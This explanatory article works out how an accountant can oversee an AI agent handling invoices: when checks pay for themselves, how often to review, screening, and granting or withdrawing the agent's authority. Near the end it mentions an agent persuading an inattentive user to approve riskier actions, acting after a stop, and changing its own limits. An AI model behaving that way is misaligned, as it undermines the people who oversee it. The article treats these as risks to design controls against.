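|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the current tax rule | 5% | 90% | 4,000 | 180 | 5 |
| Reread the figures on one clean invoice | 1% | 80% | 60 | 0.48 | 2 |
| Approve one payment in 20 seconds | 1% | 5% | 300 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

An accountant will rarely know the error rate well, but she can work out how high it must be for a check to pay. If the check costs 20, catches half of errors and avoids a loss of 10,000, the break-even rate is

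c / (d × L) = 20 / 5,000 = 0.4%

or one error in 250. She may find it easier to judge whether the agent is worse than that than to estimate its exact error rate. Planted errors can give her a figure for d.

The rule is based on averages, so someone who could lose her licence may reasonably check more than it suggests. Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, writes in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that a checkpoint may also remain necessary for audit or accountability, even if people rarely intervene there. He still expects a bank to be able to explain what risk the checkpoint controls.

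### When the software should ask

The agent could also decide when to involve the accountant. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz showed how software could make this kind of decision. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read an email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule an appointment. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in the details.

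Each response has a value if the user wants the appointment and another if not. Weighting the two by their probabilities gives the expected value of that response. With invented values on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Response | User wants an appointment | User doesn't want one | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.6p |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.3p |
| Act | 1 | 0 | p |

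The software should choose the response with the highest expected value. In this example, it does nothing when p is below about 22%, acts when p is above about 86%, and asks the user when p is in between. These thresholds depend on context. An unwanted calendar is more annoying when the user is concentrating on something else, so the software should require a higher p before opening one.

The checking rule is a version of the choice between asking and acting. Suppose an agent has a proposed action that is right with probability p. Acting without asking loses (1 − p)L on average, while asking costs c and, if the person always answers correctly, avoids the loss. The agent should therefore ask when

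(1 − p)L > c

This is the checking rule with 1 − p as the error rate and d equal to 1.

The advantage of Horvitz's approach is that the software can make a new estimate for each case. An agent that finds two valid contracts for a supplier can ask a person about that supplier's invoice without asking about the other 199. Another of his principles is that software should do less when it is uncertain. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week. Similarly, the invoice agent could show both contracts beside the invoice instead of picking one.

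But the agent needs a good estimate of p. If it has opened the 2023 guidance and seen nothing wrong, it may be almost certain that the rule is right and never ask. People should therefore decide on some checks in advance, particularly for choices where an agent can be confident and wrong.

### How often to check similar steps

Matching 200 invoices to their contracts is a series of similar steps, and the accountant can correct a wrong match before any letter goes out. She could check after every k invoices, reviewing all the matches made since the last check.

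Suppose the agent makes a new mistake on a share e of the invoices, and each mistake carries over to every later invoice until she finds it. It might start looking in the wrong contracts folder, for instance. Each check costs c, and redoing an affected invoice costs r. The checks cost c/k per invoice. A mistake starts, on average, halfway between two checks, so it affects about k/2 invoices, and the expected rework is e × r × k/2 per invoice. The total is

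c/k + erk/2

It is lowest where its slope with respect to k is zero:

−c/k² + er/2 = 0

which gives

k = √(2c / (er))

With invented values of 5 minutes per check, a 2% error rate and 5 minutes of rework per invoice, k is √100, or 10.

| Invoices between checks | Checking, minutes per invoice | Rework, minutes per invoice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 0.05 | 5.05 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
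| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 |

Checking twice as often as necessary costs no more than checking half as often as necessary, and neither is very expensive. Checking every invoice costs five times as much as checking at the best interval.

Computer engineers use the same formula to decide how often a long calculation should save its state in case the machine fails. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) gives a simplified derivation of the version Young published in 1974. The best interval is the square root of twice the product of the average time to a failure and the time needed to save. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) explains that the least time is wasted when the time spent saving equals the expected time lost, as in the third row of the table.

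*A Scalable and Extensible Checkpointing Scheme for Massively Parallel Simulations* (2017) notes that the formula assumes constant rates and works only if the time between failures is long compared with the time it takes to save. It also assumes that a failure sends the work back to the last saved state. *Dependency-Aware Rollback and Checkpoint-Restart for Distributed Task-Based Runtimes* (2017) leaves open whether the formula is accurate when software redoes only the work that depended on the failure. The accountant would want that kind of partial repair, which would reduce the rework and allow more time between checks.

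If mistakes don't carry over at all, the formula doesn't apply. A misread total on invoice 12 has no effect on invoice 13, so she can correct it at the end of step 2 with no extra work.

*When Should Users Check?* (2025) models how often people should confirm an agent's work. Its model places checks at nearly every step if the agent gets 70% or fewer of its steps right. In its simulations, tasks took longer with either very few or very many checks.

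### When the checks miss things

So far the formula has assumed that every check finds the mistake. If a check catches only a share d of mistakes, each one needs 1/d checks on average before somebody finds it. It affects about k/2 invoices before the first check and another k before each later one:

k/2 + k(1/d − 1) = k(1/d − 1/2)

The best spacing becomes

k = √(c / (er(1/d − 1/2)))

At d = 0.5, with the other numbers unchanged, this gives about 6 instead of 10. Checking more often to compensate for unreliable checks may make the reviewer less attentive, as the coding experiment with planted commands suggested, which would lower d further.

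| Invoices between checks | Share of mistakes caught | Total, minutes per invoice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 6 | 50% | 1.7 |
| 6 | 25% | 2.9 |
| 4 | 25% | 2.7 |
| 4 | 10% | 5.1 |

These figures are invented too. If the accountant moves from checking every ten invoices to checking every six and still catches half the mistakes, she saves time. If her catch rate drops to 25%, staying at ten would have been better. At that rate, the formula would give a best spacing of about 4, and if she followed it and her catch rate dropped to 10%, the total would be more than twice what it was at the start. She should measure d again after changing the spacing, and stop adding checks if d has fallen.

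The formula also treats each check as a fresh chance to find the mistake. An accountant who doesn't know that a tax rule has changed will probably miss the resulting mistake at every check, so she needs a different kind of check, such as looking up the rule.

### What review costs

For some agents, human oversight is the largest cost that grows with use. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) puts it at 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a customer-service agent in banking. Model use, which suppliers charge for by the token (a short piece of text), accounts for 20% to 25%. For an agent that signs up new bank customers, McKinsey expects risk and business experts to review 10% to 20% of runs.

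The percentages cover only variable costs, not fixed costs such as computing infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. In another of McKinsey's examples, signing up 2,500 customers a year costs $10,000 to $15,000, and doubling the number adds about $5,000. If oversight made up 70% to 75% of that $5,000, it would be roughly a quarter to three-eighths of the total cost for 2,500 customers. This estimate is rough because it combines two examples. The figures are a consultancy's own analysis, and an agent that writes code would have much higher token costs.

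Software can do some of the checking more cheaply than a person. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) compared having agents recheck their own work with having a separate model review it. On one benchmark, the best separate review raised accuracy by 9.5 percentage points and the best self-check by 6.0. On the other benchmark, the gains were similar, 6.6 points for separate review and 6.2 for self-checking. Separate review, including the agent's revisions, cost 1.00 to 1.25 times as much as running the agent without it.

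Another option is to check only where errors are likely. In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) test how errors at different points affect the result, then attach automatic checks to the weak points. Their method cost 26.0% less than another way of choosing where to check, but that figure doesn't measure the savings over checking everything.

A cheap check can also decide which work gets an expensive one. In *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026), a quick screen looks at each piece of work and sends only doubtful ones to a language model for full review. If the screen costs s, full review costs c and the screen forwards a share q, the average cost is

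s + qc

The same arrangement could send work to a person. Suppose a screen costs 0.10 per invoice and forwards 10% of invoices to the accountant, whose review costs 5 per invoice. The average cost per invoice is then 0.60, compared with 5 if she reviewed them all. However, she never sees the errors in invoices that the screen doesn't forward. If it forwards 80% of errors and she catches 70% of those, together they catch only 56%. She should therefore also check a random sample of the invoices it didn't forward, or she won't know how much it misses.

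### A form of control for each invoice step

The accounts team could combine these methods as follows. The times are invented.

| Step | What the agent or software does | What the accountant does | Her time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the rules | The agent finds and compares all versions | Looks up the current rule and chooses the guidance | 5 minutes |
| 2. Extract the figures | Software checks that the lines add up to the total | Reads the failures and a small sample | 15 minutes |
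| 3. Match the contracts | The agent matches them and asks if two could apply | Checks after every ten invoices | 100 minutes |
| 4. Decide which differences are errors | The agent groups the differences by cause | Approves or rejects each group | 30 minutes |
| 5. Correct the ledger | The agent works on a copy; software allows only approved changes | Nothing, unless the software finds a mismatch | None |
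| 6. Write to the suppliers | The agent saves drafts in an outbox | Reads each type of letter; checks recipients and attachments | 20 minutes |
| 7. Release the payments | Software releases payments that match the approved ledger and known bank details | Approves payments above 20,000 or to new accounts | 10 minutes |

This takes her three hours, compared with nearly four for the clerk who answered 680 prompts. The bigger difference is that she chooses the tax rule and, if she somehow chose the wrong one, would see 38 suppliers with the same supposed error at step 4.

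She spends more than half her time on step 3, so that is the natural place to save time once the agent has a good record.

### Giving an agent more authority

Suppose the matching error rate turns out to be 0.5% instead of 2%. The best spacing, if her checks catch every mistake, rises to

√(2 × 5 / (0.005 × 5)) = 20

and the time spent on step 3 falls from 100 minutes to 50. A quarter of the errors allows twice the spacing.

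She needs a long record to be confident that the rate is that low, as with the invented tool that failed once in 100 uses. At an error rate of 0.5%, the chance of 600 clean matches in a row is about 5% (0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so about 600 clean matches, or three months of invoices, would be reasonable evidence that the rate is no higher. If her checks catch only half the mistakes, she would need about six months of clean matches.

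The agent's choice of tax guidance can be tested only once a month, so 600 tests without an error would take fifty years. She should keep making that choice herself, however well the agent matches contracts. The agent's authority should therefore grow one step at a time, based on its record at that step. Even then, she should keep checking a sample, because if she stops, she won't find the agent's errors and its record will seem perfect.

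Feng and colleagues propose a more formal limit, in which an outside body certifies the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A tester first runs the agent without help, then adds approvals, advice and closer collaboration until it succeeds often enough, which would show how much help it needs on the tested tasks. This test is hard to reconcile with their view that autonomy is separate from ability, since a capable agent designed to ask many questions might pass without help. They present both the certificates and the test as early ideas.

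The certificate would become invalid if the agent's model, tools or surroundings changed, and the developer would have to renew it. The accounts team could adopt the same principle without any outside body:

| What happens | What the team withdraws |
|---|---|
| The supplier changes the model, its instructions or its tools | All the extra authority, until the agent has repeated some old jobs correctly |
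| New kinds of invoice arrive, such as foreign ones | The extra authority for those invoices |
| A serious mistake gets past a reduced check | The extra authority for that step, and for any earlier step where the mistake began |
| The accountant's catch rate on planted errors falls | Any authority granted on the strength of her recent checks |
| The log has gaps, or the agent acts after a stop | All authority, until someone has found the cause |

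Software can enforce most of these withdrawals immediately. A person should decide on extensions, and the agent should not be able to change its own limits. Feng and colleagues worry that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. The accountant should therefore base an extension on the log and her own checks, and disregard the agent's opinion that it no longer needs checking.

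Changing an agent's authority while it works is harder. In The Business Times, Wei You Pan recalls asking a senior banker whether the bank could adjust an agent's mandate immediately when circumstances changed. The banker said the question was difficult and needed more analysis. A team that can't yet do this could settle for software that reduces the agent's authority during a job but increases it only after the job is finished.
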